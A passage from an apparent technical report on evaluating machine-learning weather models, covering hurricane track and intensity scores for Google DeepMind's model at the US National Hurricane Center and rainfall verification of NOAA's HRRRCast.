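McGovern and colleagues compared several learned models, including AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with HRES and found that no model was best in every case. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, AIFS was the only learned model to beat HRES on the highest temperature at every lead time, and none beat it on the lowest temperature. On severe thunderstorm days, the learned models predicted the affected areas better than HRES. For tropical cyclones, they mostly predicted landfall pressure better than HRES in the Western Hemisphere, but their errors in landfall wind were larger throughout the Eastern Hemisphere. A model said to predict "intensity" well may therefore predict pressure well but not wind.

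The benchmark adds marginal days, on which the weather was less severe, for heat, cold and thunderstorms, so that it does not reward a model that always predicts disaster. These days showed that the learned models that did well on thunderstorm outbreaks also tended to forecast too much severe weather on marginal days. The benchmark has no such check for tropical cyclones. All 98 storms made landfall, so it does not penalize a model that forecasts too many landfalls, although a false landfall forecast can lead a city to evacuate unnecessarily. The first version also does not measure rainfall, and it scores only single forecasts, not ensembles.

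### Fitting models to the test

McGovern and colleagues chose recent years because developers often leave them out of training. However, versions 1.0 and 1.1 of AIFS Single were trained on data up to 2022, including the Pacific Northwest heatwave, so that case is a fair test only of the earlier, pre-operational version. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that some newer models train on the whole archive, and argue that developers should hold back the five years to keep a common test. Developers who do so give up recent data that would probably improve the live forecast.

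A model can also fit a test it has never trained on, because developers who try many versions and keep the one with the best score select partly for luck. In the test of AIFS-TC over the North Atlantic and East Pacific, the 95% interval for the average error was 9.3 to 12.4 knots, which implies a standard error of about 0.8. Among 20 equally good systems with independent errors of that size, the luckiest would appear about 1.5 knots better than it is, while the gap between AIFS-TC and the official forecasts was only 0.3 knots. Versions of one model scored on the same storms have correlated errors, so the real effect would be smaller. But an agent that can build a competitive system in hours also makes it easy to try 20 of them, so it matters that Allen and colleagues kept data from 2025 out of development.

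Bröcker and colleagues see no easy solution to the problem that standard test data make comparisons fair but encourage developers to fit their models to those data. They also ask whether it is circular to train and judge a model by the same score, and whether it would be unfair to judge it by a different one. For a warning service, the possible unfairness matters less than the circularity, because a port that loses its cranes is no better off if the model was trained to minimise some other error. Bröcker and colleagues also want developers to report measures on which their models do badly, though they admit that it is unclear how to find such measures. The forecasters who spot rain over a desert are one source, and each fault they find could become a permanent test for later versions.

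The surest protection is to test a model on weather that occurred after its developers froze it. ECMWF and NOAA get new data for this every day, and a shared benchmark could add each season's storms and retire cases that developers have used too often. However, extreme events accumulate slowly. Even in the test of AIFS-TC, all the Category 5 cases from the North Atlantic and East Pacific in 2025 came from two storms.

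## Google DeepMind's model at the US National Hurricane Center

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official forecasts for tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. After each season, it scores those forecasts and the model predictions behind them as originally issued. In 2025, it began using and scoring a machine-learning cyclone model built by Google DeepMind. By October 2026, forecasters were relying on that model when deciding which part of the Gulf Coast to warn about Hurricane Isaias.

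NOAA calls the arrangement a partnership between NHC and Google. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry says in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) that the model appeared in June 2025 and was trained on past global weather and about 45 years of cyclone records. The model produces an ensemble of forecasts, and NHC's scores are for the ensemble average.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, then NHC's science officer, describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning and building trust. Staff tested the new models before using them for any decision, and forecasters began consulting them as guidance during the 2025 season as they gained experience. The models had no long track record, and Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of that season nobody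 knew how much weight to give Google's forecasts.

By August 2026, the center's forecasters were using the model routinely. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 9* (2026), the official track lay between Google's track and that of HCCA, a weighted blend of models. Six hours later, in *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 10* (2026), the official track lay closest to Google's.

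### How the centre scores forecasts

While a storm is active, NHC forecasts its position and strongest sustained wind every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the season, analysts review all the data and estimate each storm's most likely path and strength, known as the best track. Cangialosi and colleagues then compare each forecast with it. Track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions of the storm's centre, and intensity error is the size of the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

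Some seasons have harder storms than others, so NHC also calculates skill:

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b.

Here e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b that of a baseline, a simple statistical model that uses only the recent behaviour of the storm and the behaviour of past storms, with no information about the current state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the error of official intensity forecasts two days ahead was 13.7 knots, 37% above the average of the previous five years. But the storms were also much harder to forecast. The baseline's error rose by 40%, to 23.1 knots, so skill increased slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%.

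A model that ran only for storms that were easy to forecast would seem more accurate than it is, so NHC compares models over identical cases and leaves out any model that was available less than two-thirds of the time.

Some models finish too late for forecasters to use their latest run. The official forecast for noon (Universal Time) goes out at 3 p.m., but the noon run of the American global model, the GFS, isn't ready until about 4 p.m. Forecasters instead take the 6 a.m. run and shift it so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position and strength at noon. NHC scores these adjusted versions, so the scores don't reflect data that arrived after the forecasters' deadline.

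Lowry points out in Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) that measuring a forecast's error only by distance can hide what matters on the coast. If a storm moves at 25 km/h, a 100 km error along its path changes the arrival by four hours, while a 100 km error to the side puts the landfall in a different county. During Erin, HCCA predicted the timing of the turn better than Google's model did, although HCCA's average error was higher.

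HCCA is a consensus forecast, meaning that it combines several models. The simplest consensus is a plain average, without HCCA's weights and bias corrections. A plain average can do harm when one model is much better than the others. Suppose two unbiased models have errors with correlation ρ, and the weaker model's typical error is r times the better one's. Their plain average beats the better model only if

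r² + 2ρr < 3.

If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a plain average of their forecasts beats the better model only when the worse model's error is less than 1.3 times the better model's. Three days ahead in the Atlantic in 2025, the error of ECMWF's physics-based model was about 1.5 times that of Google's. If their errors had that correlation, a plain average would have been worse than Google's model alone. A blend with nearly 90% of the weight on Google's model would have been very slightly better, but nobody could have known that weight in June 2025.

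### The 2025 results

These are average errors over identical cases, with the track errors converted to kilometres:

| Ocean and lead time | Track, official (km) | Track, Google (km) | Track, HCCA (km) | Wind, official (knots) | Wind, Google (knots) | Wind, HCCA (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 58 | 49 | 58 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Atlantic, 2 days | 91 | 77 | 97 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
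| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 | 123 | 162 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 | 321 | 301 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 | 51 | 49 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 76 | 72 | 80 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 | 84 | 106 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 | 162 | 225 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

Google's model generally had the most accurate track forecasts in 2025. Its track error was 18% lower than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic and 22% lower at five days in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues call the Atlantic advantage slight, but 18% seems larger than that. Hogsett's statement that the official forecast outperforms any individual model may hold for the longer record, but it doesn't fit the 2025 track results.

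The model's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official forecasts in the Atlantic but less accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. Physics-based models designed for hurricanes were also more accurate in the eastern Pacific beyond two days.

Forecasters could see Google's output, so the official forecast isn't an independent competitor. Lowry thinks the model improved their forecasts. Official errors usually rise when the GFS has a bad year, but in 2025 official track errors were below their recent average even though the GFS's five-day Atlantic error was the largest in 20 years. He credits Google's model with counteracting the GFS, but adds that forecasters had also recognised early that the GFS was performing poorly and given it less weight. The scores can't separate the two effects.

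Google's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so the comparison excludes them. The fifth Pacific storm, Erick, intensified rapidly before it struck southern Mexico as a Category 3 hurricane. NHC badly underestimated how much it would strengthen, so the Pacific wind scores exclude one of the season's hardest and most dangerous cases. For track, Cangialosi and colleagues ran a separate comparison without Google's model and found no notable change in the official forecast's ranking.

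### Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

Hurricane Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025 and struck Jamaica a week later with winds of 160 knots (296 km/h), which tied the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall. It killed 93 people across the region, 45 of them in Jamaica.

Melissa's track was hard to forecast because the steering winds were weak and the models disagreed. The GFS repeatedly forecast that Melissa would turn out to sea, and its five-day track error averaged about 800 km. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of only 40 knots, NHC predicted a Category 4 hurricane of 125 knots over western Jamaica. NHC's four-day position forecast was off by only 20 km, and NHC gave nearly three days' notice that Melissa would arrive as a Category 5.

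Forecasters rarely predict such an increase so early, because wrongly forecasting a catastrophe can do serious harm. Lowry reports that Google's model gave them extra confidence to do so in this case. Google's *Ask a Scientist* goes further, crediting the model's confident predictions with helping NHC issue a historic forecast. It says that an extra day of warning let the Jamaican authorities make life-saving preparations.

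Reinhart's scores support part of this. Google's model predicted the track as well as the official forecast or slightly better, and far better than every other individual model. But the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead, so the forecasters were not simply copying the model's winds. The model probably made a bold forecast easier to defend. It is unknown how much later that forecast would have come without the model, or how many lives the difference saved.

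The "extra day" also appears in Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), where it is best read as a measure of average accuracy. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) cites a test on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, in which the model's five-day track error was 230 km, against 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. NHC's own Atlantic error in 2025 grew by about 100 km between the fourth day and the fifth, so reducing the error by 140 km makes a five-day forecast roughly as good as a four-day forecast used to be. Official warnings do not automatically go out a day sooner, because NHC issues them about 36 hours before dangerous conditions are expected.

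Hogsett also cites Melissa as a success for the AI models, but he warns against judging a model by one storm and notes that the traditional models did better in others.

### Hurricane Lowell, September 2026

Lowell passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September 2026. In the 72 hours before its closest approach, its track shifted far enough east to put the islands at risk of a direct hit. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Google's model had much lower track errors for Lowell than any competitor, including the official forecast. But the model's early forecasts jumped back and forth before settling on the eastward trend, while NHC moved its forecast track steadily east.

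An invented example shows how a forecast can have the lower average error and still be harder to use. Five successive runs predict where a storm will cross a coast, and the numbers give the distance in kilometres west (W) or east (E) of the true landfall:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average error | Average change between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 W | 60 E | 50 W | 40 E | 10 W | 40 | 88 |
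| Official | 90 W | 70 W | 50 W | 30 W | 10 W | 50 | 20 |

Suppose each town evacuates when the predicted landfall is within 75 km. Under the model's forecasts, a town 100 km east of the true landfall would receive an evacuation order after the second run and another after the fourth, each withdrawn after the next run. Under the official forecast, that town would never receive an order. The town at the landfall point would receive its order after the model's first run, but only after the second official forecast. The steadier official forecast would therefore prevent two needless evacuations in the eastern town but delay the order at the landfall point by six hours.

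James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the scores, plotted successive forecasts for the time of Lowell's closest approach to Hawaii. It looked to him as though the official forecast had settled on the right track faster than Google's, and with steadier timing. An average over all of Lowell's forecasts would not show this, because it gives the approach to Hawaii the same weight as any day on the open ocean.

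### The price of a steady forecast

NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid abrupt changes in its forecasts. Lowry explains that forecasters want to be sure a shift is a real trend before they adjust a forecast substantially, because costly decisions depend on every forecast. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the official Atlantic forecasts four and five days ahead changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the American, European and British global models, and were also more accurate. They also changed less than a plain average of models, and were about as accurate. Cangialosi and colleagues do not include Google's model in this comparison.

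The price of steadiness can be estimated with a simple rule. Suppose a forecaster moves the official track only a fraction α of the way towards each new model run:

new track = old track + α × (model track − old track).

If the runs scatter at random around the right answer, the rule multiplies their typical error by √(α / (2 − α)). With α equal to one third, this factor is 0.45, so the rule removes more than half of the scatter. If instead a 150 km shift in the model's forecast is real, the first official forecast is 100 km out, and the fourth, issued 18 hours later, is still 30 km out. Those 18 hours are half of the 36 hours' notice that an official warning normally gives.

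Forecasters can't be certain at the time whether the latest shift in a model's forecast is noise, but they have some evidence to judge by. A jump in one run of one model, with no new observations behind it, is likely to be noise. A shift is more likely to be real if it appears in several independent models or after an aircraft has measured the storm. Forecasters also have less reason to be cautious about shifts in a better model, because less of the change between its runs is noise.

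NHC could also check its archive for official tracks that repeatedly shift in the same direction. If a forecast uses all the available evidence, nobody can predict the direction of its next change. Repeated shifts in one direction, as in the forecasts for Lowell, suggest that forecasters could have moved the track sooner. One storm is not enough to establish this, because the evidence may have arrived gradually. A tendency across hundreds of forecasts would be hard to explain in any other way, and would measure how much information forecasters leave out through caution.

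A large evacuation takes a long time and is hard to reverse, so a sudden shift in the forecast track that the next model run cancels can do lasting damage. But a late change to the forecast harms people who have just come into danger more than people who have just left it. Forecasters can allow for this by extending watches and warnings to the newly threatened coast while moving the track line slowly. Cangialosi and colleagues argue that steady forecasts give users a more reliable basis for planning, but they measure only the forecasts, not the evacuations.

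### Hurricane Isaias, October 2026

Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026. The physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would strike Louisiana or Mississippi, while the machine-learning models predicted a stronger, faster one that would reach Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

At 4 a.m. Central time on Wednesday 7 October, Isaias had just become a tropical storm with winds of 40 mph (35 knots). The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026) forecast rapid strengthening and said that hurricane watches would probably follow that day. EconoTimes reports that at 10 a.m. forecasters moved the track east. It was still west of the tracks from Google's model and HCCA, but the forecasters issued a range of coastal watches because of the faster, stronger forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance.

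That afternoon, Lucey (2026) reported the change to viewers in Mississippi in *Tropical Storm Isaias continues to strengthen, track shifting east*. By 10 p.m., NHC was issuing warnings and still giving Google's model and HCCA the most weight.

The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), from 4 a.m. on Thursday 8 October, reports that the physics-based models still placed the track further west than the learned models did. The forecaster relied on Google's model and HCCA, which "have been our best performing track guidance this year". The hurricane warning now ran from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the eastern edge of Bay County, Florida.

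Hurricane Isaias's centre came ashore near Destin, Florida, at about 8:35 p.m. on Friday (Boggs, 2026, *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall in western Florida Panhandle as Category 2 storm*). Thursday morning's forecast positions put the landfall near the eastern end of the Alabama coast, roughly 100 km too far west, which is close to the National Hurricane Center's usual error at that range. The forecast timing was right to within an hour or two. By landfall, Destin had been under a hurricane warning for at least 40 hours. A resident who looked only at the forecast track might have felt safer than one who read the warning.

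*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports preliminary scores from the weather company HurriLab. HurriLab used the fair energy score, which is like the fair CRPS but uses distances on a map instead of differences in temperature. Google's models scored best, followed by the learned ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA, with both centres' physics-based ensembles well behind. The physics-based ensembles had more than twice the five-year average track error and predicted that the storm would make landfall at least a day later than it did. Three days ahead, Google's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours.

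Hogsett founded HurriLab in June 2026, after leading the adoption of learned models at NHC, so he is not a neutral judge of them. But NHC published its account of the split, including which side it leaned towards, before the landfall, so it did not pick the winning side in hindsight.

The model did less well on intensity. On Thursday morning Isaias had winds of 70 knots, and NHC forecast that they would reach 95 knots a day later, just short of a major hurricane. That was at the higher end of the guidance and close to HCCA and Google's model. By Friday morning the winds had reached 120 mph (about 105 knots), according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Hurricane Isaias strengthens to category 3 storm on way to Florida* (2026). The official forecast was about 10 knots too low, an ordinary error for a one-day forecast. It had also predicted that stronger winds aloft would weaken the storm before it reached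 the coast, and Isaias made landfall at about 90 knots, almost exactly as forecast.

In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), NHC director Michael Brennan says the official blend predicted the intensity of Isaias more accurately than Google's model, but he gives no figures. The two were close on Thursday morning, so most of the difference presumably came from forecasts at other times.

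### The 2026 season so far

NHC has not yet published its official scores for 2026; it published those for 2025 at the end of March 2026. The fullest figures for the current season are Franklin's preliminary ones, which cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. In these figures, Google's model had the lowest track error of all the publicly available guidance, and its five-day error was as much as 30% below the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the best. By mid-October, after Isaias, Lowry reported that the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both oceans.

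Franklin's figures exclude ECMWF's models, both physics-based and learned, so "best" means best among the models included. No Atlantic hurricane formed before October, so the September scores do not cover strong Atlantic storms.

### Right for unknown reasons

Forecasters are still uneasy about the model despite its record. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that he is a little uncomfortable because forecasters like to know why an answer is right, and he does not know why the model's answers are right. Lowry calls it the best model anyone has seen, but says that nobody knows why it gets a forecast right or wrong. Hogsett expects a fuller explanation in a few years.

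In the Isaias discussion, the forecaster explained the expected turn to the north by a ridge of high pressure building over the Atlantic and a trough digging in over Texas. Both groups of models predicted the turn, so this reasoning did not settle how far east the storm would go. The forecaster cited the models' track record on that question.

The model's record is a good reason to trust it as long as the model, its input and the kind of storm stay much the same. ECMWF's false rain showed how a change of input can spoil forecasts overnight, and the FourCastNet model trained without strong cyclones had excellent scores until it had to forecast one. A forecaster could use an explanation of the model's forecast to spot such a failure before it shows in the scores, but only if the explanation is correct.

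Physics-based models can also be hard to diagnose. When the GFS had its worst season in 20 years, nobody could immediately say why, and Lowry expected NOAA's modellers to need some time to find out. But developers can check these models part by part for the fault, and forecasters can use the output to reason about the storm's environment. Cangialosi, in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, rates the learned models as good for track and intensity but not for analysing the environment. The Isaias forecaster weighed wind shear and warm water, both part of that environment, when choosing an intensity.

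Forecasters can decide case by case whether to rely on a model's record or require an explanation of its forecasts. Two good seasons seem enough to justify favoring Google's model over physics-based models that have done worse when deciding whether to shift a storm's forecast track. The same record gives much less support for following the model when it predicts a sudden increase in strength.

### Two seasons and rapid intensification

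Two seasons provide fairly strong evidence that Google's model is good at forecasting storm tracks. In 2025 it had the lowest three-day track error in each ocean among 12 models and consensus forecasts. One of the 12 had to come first, but if all were equally good, the same one would have only a one-in-12 chance of leading again the next year. The model's repeat lead was by a wide margin, in more than one ocean, and on storms that had not formed when the first season ended.

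The 103 three-day Atlantic forecasts in the 2025 comparison are weaker evidence than 103 independent forecasts would be, because they came from at most 11 storms and successive forecasts of one storm share many of their errors. Cangialosi also notes that the best model often changes from season to season, partly because developers change the models. Lowry says updates to AI models can take weeks or months, so the two seasons' scores may be for different versions of Google's model.

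The evidence is weakest on rapid intensification, which the model may forecast poorly. Lowry points out that training a model to minimise error smooths its forecasts, which can spread a sudden rise in intensity over several days. Averaging the ensemble can flatten the rise further and hide the members that predicted it.

Cangialosi and colleagues count 23 episodes of rapid intensification in the Atlantic in 2025, about 10% of the 240 forecasts NHC issued, so they appear to be counting forecast periods, several of which can fall within one burst of strengthening. Reinhart lists only four storms that intensified rapidly: Erin, Gabrielle, Humberto and Melissa. If a model detected three of four such storms, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 19% to 99%.

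NHC's forecasters have a longer record. From 2023 to 2025, their Atlantic forecasts had smaller errors than the models' at nearly every lead time when rapid intensification occurred or was forecast. They also had a higher critical success index, but that score covers only storms that did intensify rapidly, so it leaves out false alarms for storms such as Jerry, which did not strengthen the way NHC had predicted in 2025.

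Cangialosi and colleagues do not score Google's model separately on rapid intensification. The nearest evidence is the test of ECMWF's cyclone correction, in which its error on such cases was slightly, but not significantly, larger than that of the official forecasts.

Isaias is one more Atlantic storm, and Brennan's account of it favours the forecasters. Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) announced the open release of the model, so researchers can look for further cases in the archive. Only storms that the developers kept out of training would be a fair test, though, and the training records go back 45 years. At four storms a season, it would take a decade to collect 40 new Atlantic storms, and Google will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

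## Heavy rain and thunderstorms: verifying forecasts at local scale

Thunderstorm forecasts are harder to score than hurricane forecasts. Forecasters can follow a hurricane for a week and score their forecasts by the position of its centre, but a thunderstorm may last an hour and cover a few kilometres, and dozens can form in one afternoon. A forecast may predict the right number and strength of storms but put each one over the wrong town. Common scores rate that forecast below one with no storms at all, so the model a weather service prefers can depend on which score it uses.

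### HRRRCast and its training data

For local storms, US forecasters use the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based model that has been operational since 2014. Its grid points are 3 km apart, close enough to calculate much of the circulation in a thunderstorm directly, which a global model has to approximate. NOAA is testing HRRRCast, a machine-learning counterpart that needs less computing. *HRRRCast* (Abdi, Jankov and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which was trained on three years of HRRR analyses on a 6 km grid. *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates later versions that use the full 3 km grid and data from October 2016 to June 2025.

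HRRRCast predicts temperature, humidity and wind at 20 levels of the atmosphere, along with hourly rain, cloud and visibility. It also predicts radar reflectivity, the strength of the echo a radar would receive from rain or hail. It starts from HRRR's analysis and uses the global GFS model's forecast for the hours ahead, so it partly works by adding local detail to a physics-based forecast. According to NOAA's *HRRRCast*, it runs every hour, forecasting 48 hours ahead in four of the daily runs and 18 hours ahead in the others. NOAA's *New upgrades to HRRR-Cast*, from November 2025, describes the system as experimental and lists operational use as a later goal.

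HRRR's analyses contain no usable rain totals, so HRRRCast's developers took their rain training data from HRRR's forecasts. HRRRCast therefore learns to reproduce HRRR's forecast rain, including its errors. Carpenter and colleagues suggest training on radar-based totals in future.

More than 90% of the training samples are weak events, so plain squared error would mostly reward HRRRCast for getting quiet weather right. The developers multiplied the error on rain and reflectivity by a weight that rises smoothly from 1 for common values to 3 for rare, intense ones. In effect, the model trains as if intense storms were up to three times as common. If the true chance of an intense storm is 10%, a weight of 3 raises the chance that the model learns to

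0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 25%.

A weight of 800, which some very short-range rain models use for the most extreme values, would raise it to 99%. A moderate weight can correct a model that forecasts too few intense storms, but a very high one makes it forecast too many. In tests on the 6 km grid, a weight of 3 improved forecasts of heavy rain and strong echoes. Raising the weight to 5 improved rain forecasts little further and made the range of reflectivity values less realistic.

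### The double penalty

Suppose 40 mm of rain falls in one of ten grid cells in a row, each 3 km wide. These are three possible forecasts, in millimetres:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Displaced storm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 320 |
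| Blurred rain | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| No rain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 160 |

The displaced forecast has the right amount of rain in an equally small area, but 6 km from where it fell. Its squared error counts this one mistake twice, as 40² for the missed rain in cell 4 and 40² for the false rain in cell 6. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of no rain is penalised only for the missed rain. The blurred forecast scores best, although 8 mm of rain would not cause concern. Training on squared error pushes models towards such blurred forecasts.

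The critical success index doesn't solve the problem. If a warning requires 20 mm, none of the three forecasts has a hit, so all score zero, even though a forecaster would find the one with the displaced storm far more useful than the other two.

### The fractions skill score

A score can give credit for near misses by comparing neighbourhoods instead of single cells. The fractions skill score (FSS) first marks each cell as 1 if the rain reaches a chosen threshold and 0 if it does not. It then centres a window on each cell in turn and compares the fraction of marked cells in the forecast, F, with the observed fraction, O:

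FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / (ΣF² + ΣO²).

The sums run over all the windows. A perfect match scores 1, and a forecast whose windows never overlap the observed ones scores 0.

With a window of three cells, the observed fraction is 1/3 for windows centred on cells 3, 4 and 5, and zero elsewhere. For the displaced storm, the forecast fraction is 1/3 at cells 5, 6 and 7. The two differ at four cells, so the upper sum is 4/9. The lower sums come to 6/9, and the score is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. The same calculation for other windows and for the blurred forecast gives:

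| Window | Displaced storm, threshold 5 or 20 mm | Blurred rain, threshold 20 mm | Blurred rain, threshold 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell (3 km) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 cells (9 km) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5 cells (15 km) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

With a 20 mm threshold, the forecast with the displaced storm scores higher than the blurred one once the window is wider than one cell. With a 5 mm threshold, the blurred forecast still scores higher in the two smaller windows. A fractions skill score (FSS) therefore means little unless its threshold and window are stated. A wide window can also hide location errors that matter, since an error of 6 km may put the rain in a different river's catchment.

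### Scoring HRRRCast as it runs

NOAA scores HRRRCast in near-real time. As observations arrive, a verification tool compares recent forecasts from HRRRCast and HRRR with radar-based rain estimates and weather-station readings. Both models are scored on the same weather, all of it later than the training data.

Carpenter and colleagues report results from 20 March to 9 October 2026. This is how HRRRCast compared with HRRR on the critical success index, with the rain rates that a common formula assigns to each reflectivity, measured in dBZ:

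| Reflectivity | Approximate rain rate | One HRRRCast forecast | HRRRCast ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dBZ | 0.6 mm/h | Better | Better |
| 30 dBZ | 2.7 mm/h | About equal | Better |
| 40 dBZ | 11.5 mm/h | Slightly worse | Better |

The ensemble had 9 members until July and 18 after that. An average of many forecasts usually has an advantage over a single run, so the single HRRRCast forecast is the fairer test of the learned model. The ensemble column shows what forecasters gain from running the model many times, which is practical because each run takes little computing power.

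None of these rain rates is extreme, and by 45 dBZ both models scored close to zero. For hourly rain of one inch (25 mm), the HRRRCast ensemble matched HRRR or did modestly better over the whole period. In the last two months, when the strongest version was running, the ensemble was clearly better, and its advantage extended to about three inches an hour.

For single forecasts at 40 dBZ, the two models had about the same FSS in 6 km windows, but HRRRCast scored clearly higher in windows of 30 and 90 km. It put intense storms in the right area more often, though it was no better at predicting their exact location.

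For warnings, the probabilities matter more. Carpenter and colleagues compared the HRRRCast ensemble with NOAA's High-Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF), which combines several physics-based models, on three-hour rainfall totals from 27 July to 9 October. HRRRCast's root mean square error was 9% lower, and its Brier score for totals above 25 mm was better at every lead time they compared. But its members differed far too little from one another, even though the developers try to create variety by feeding most of them GFS data shifted by an hour or more at longer lead times.

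When HRRRCast gave its highest probabilities of more than 25 mm of rain, that much fell about 39% of the time, compared with about 16% for HREF. HRRRCast was more reliable, but most of these forecasts were still not followed by that much rain. Someone whose protection costs half the potential loss, like the second port in the earlier example, should not have acted on them.

The HREF benchmark is also scheduled to be replaced by a newer physics-based system on 31 August 2026, according to Turner's *Update on NOAA's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh Forecast Models*. Carpenter and colleagues compare HRRRCast with the new system's ensemble on one case, a line of storms on 19 May 2026. HRRRCast predicted the line's position more accurately 30 hours ahead, but a single case that the developers selected is weak evidence of which system is better.

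### What monitoring can miss

Continuous scoring is good at exposing sudden faults. If HRRRCast began to forecast false rain, as ECMWF's model did in 2025, its scores would drop while HRRR's stayed the same. A bad HRRR analysis would be harder to notice by comparing the two models, because both start from it. That analysis should stay consistent, since HRRR had its last major upgrade in December 2020 and NOAA (2026) intends to leave the system frozen, but the GFS data can still change. Fixing a fault takes time once it is found, because training the 3 km model took about six weeks on eight processors.

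Changes in how well a model forecasts rare events take much longer to detect. If an update raised the share of flash floods that a model misses from 20% to 40%, a service would need about 80 independent floods before the update and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Three versions of HRRRCast ran in less than seven months, so collecting 80 floods for each would have required more than one independent flood a day on average. That may be possible across the United States in summer, but a forecast office that covers part of one state would probably have to wait years for enough floods.

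The version changes also make the good results from the last two months harder to interpret. The ensemble had doubled in size shortly before, and those months cover only late summer and early autumn. Comparing HRRRCast with HRRR on the same days accounts for how difficult the weather was to forecast, but HRRRCast may be stronger in that season. The seven-month record contains no winter storms.

The tool does not yet compare HRRRCast's cloud, visibility and atmospheric instability forecasts with observations. Carpenter and colleagues instead checked these against HRRR's analyses, which may favour a model trained to reproduce them.

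### Right place, wrong shape

Forecasters also look at the shape of storms, because a long line and a scatter of separate cells bring different dangers. Carpenter and colleagues measured this by treating each connected patch of at least 40 dBZ as a storm and comparing average sizes:

fragmentation = average area of observed storms / average area of forecast storms.

A value above 1 means the forecast storms are too small. HRRR scored about 0.65 to 0.75, so its storms were roughly 40% too large on average. Counting storms down to 144 km², HRRRCast mostly scored between 1.3 and 2.0, so its storms were mostly between half and three-quarters of the observed size. HRRRCast placed storms closer to their true positions than HRRR did, but broke them into too many pieces.

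HRRRCast's developers suspect that its long time step makes its storms less realistic. HRRR recalculates the atmosphere every few seconds, while HRRRCast advances at least an hour at a time and has to represent everything a storm does in between in a single step. They also suspect that the training data contribute to the problem, because they carry over HRRR's own smoothing. Other learned models with ten-minute steps produce more realistic storms, but their errors accumulate so fast that most are useful for only about six hours. Carpenter and colleagues consider poor storm structure beyond 12 hours a fundamental limitation of current learned models. That may be too strong, since they cite one model that ran stably for 24 hours in ten-minute steps.

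This fault would hardly affect an FSS with a wide window, because the score measures how much of the window the rain covers, regardless of whether it comes from one storm or five. A service that relied on the FSS alone could choose a model whose maps mislead forecasters about the type of storm to expect.

### Extreme rain at US weather stations

The double penalty can reverse the ranking of a learned and a physics-based model. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compares the physics-based HRRR with a version of the learned model GraphCast that starts from the GFS analysis. It checks 973 forecasts for the United States from January 2022 to August 2024, each up to 48 hours ahead, against rain gauges at weather stations.

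The thresholds for each station are the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rainfall in ERA5. A year has about 1,460 six-hour periods, so a place should exceed the lower threshold about 15 times a year and the higher one once or twice. Gauge readings may exceed them more often, because ERA5 underestimates rainfall over the United States. Rain above these thresholds is heavy, but most of it is well short of a record.

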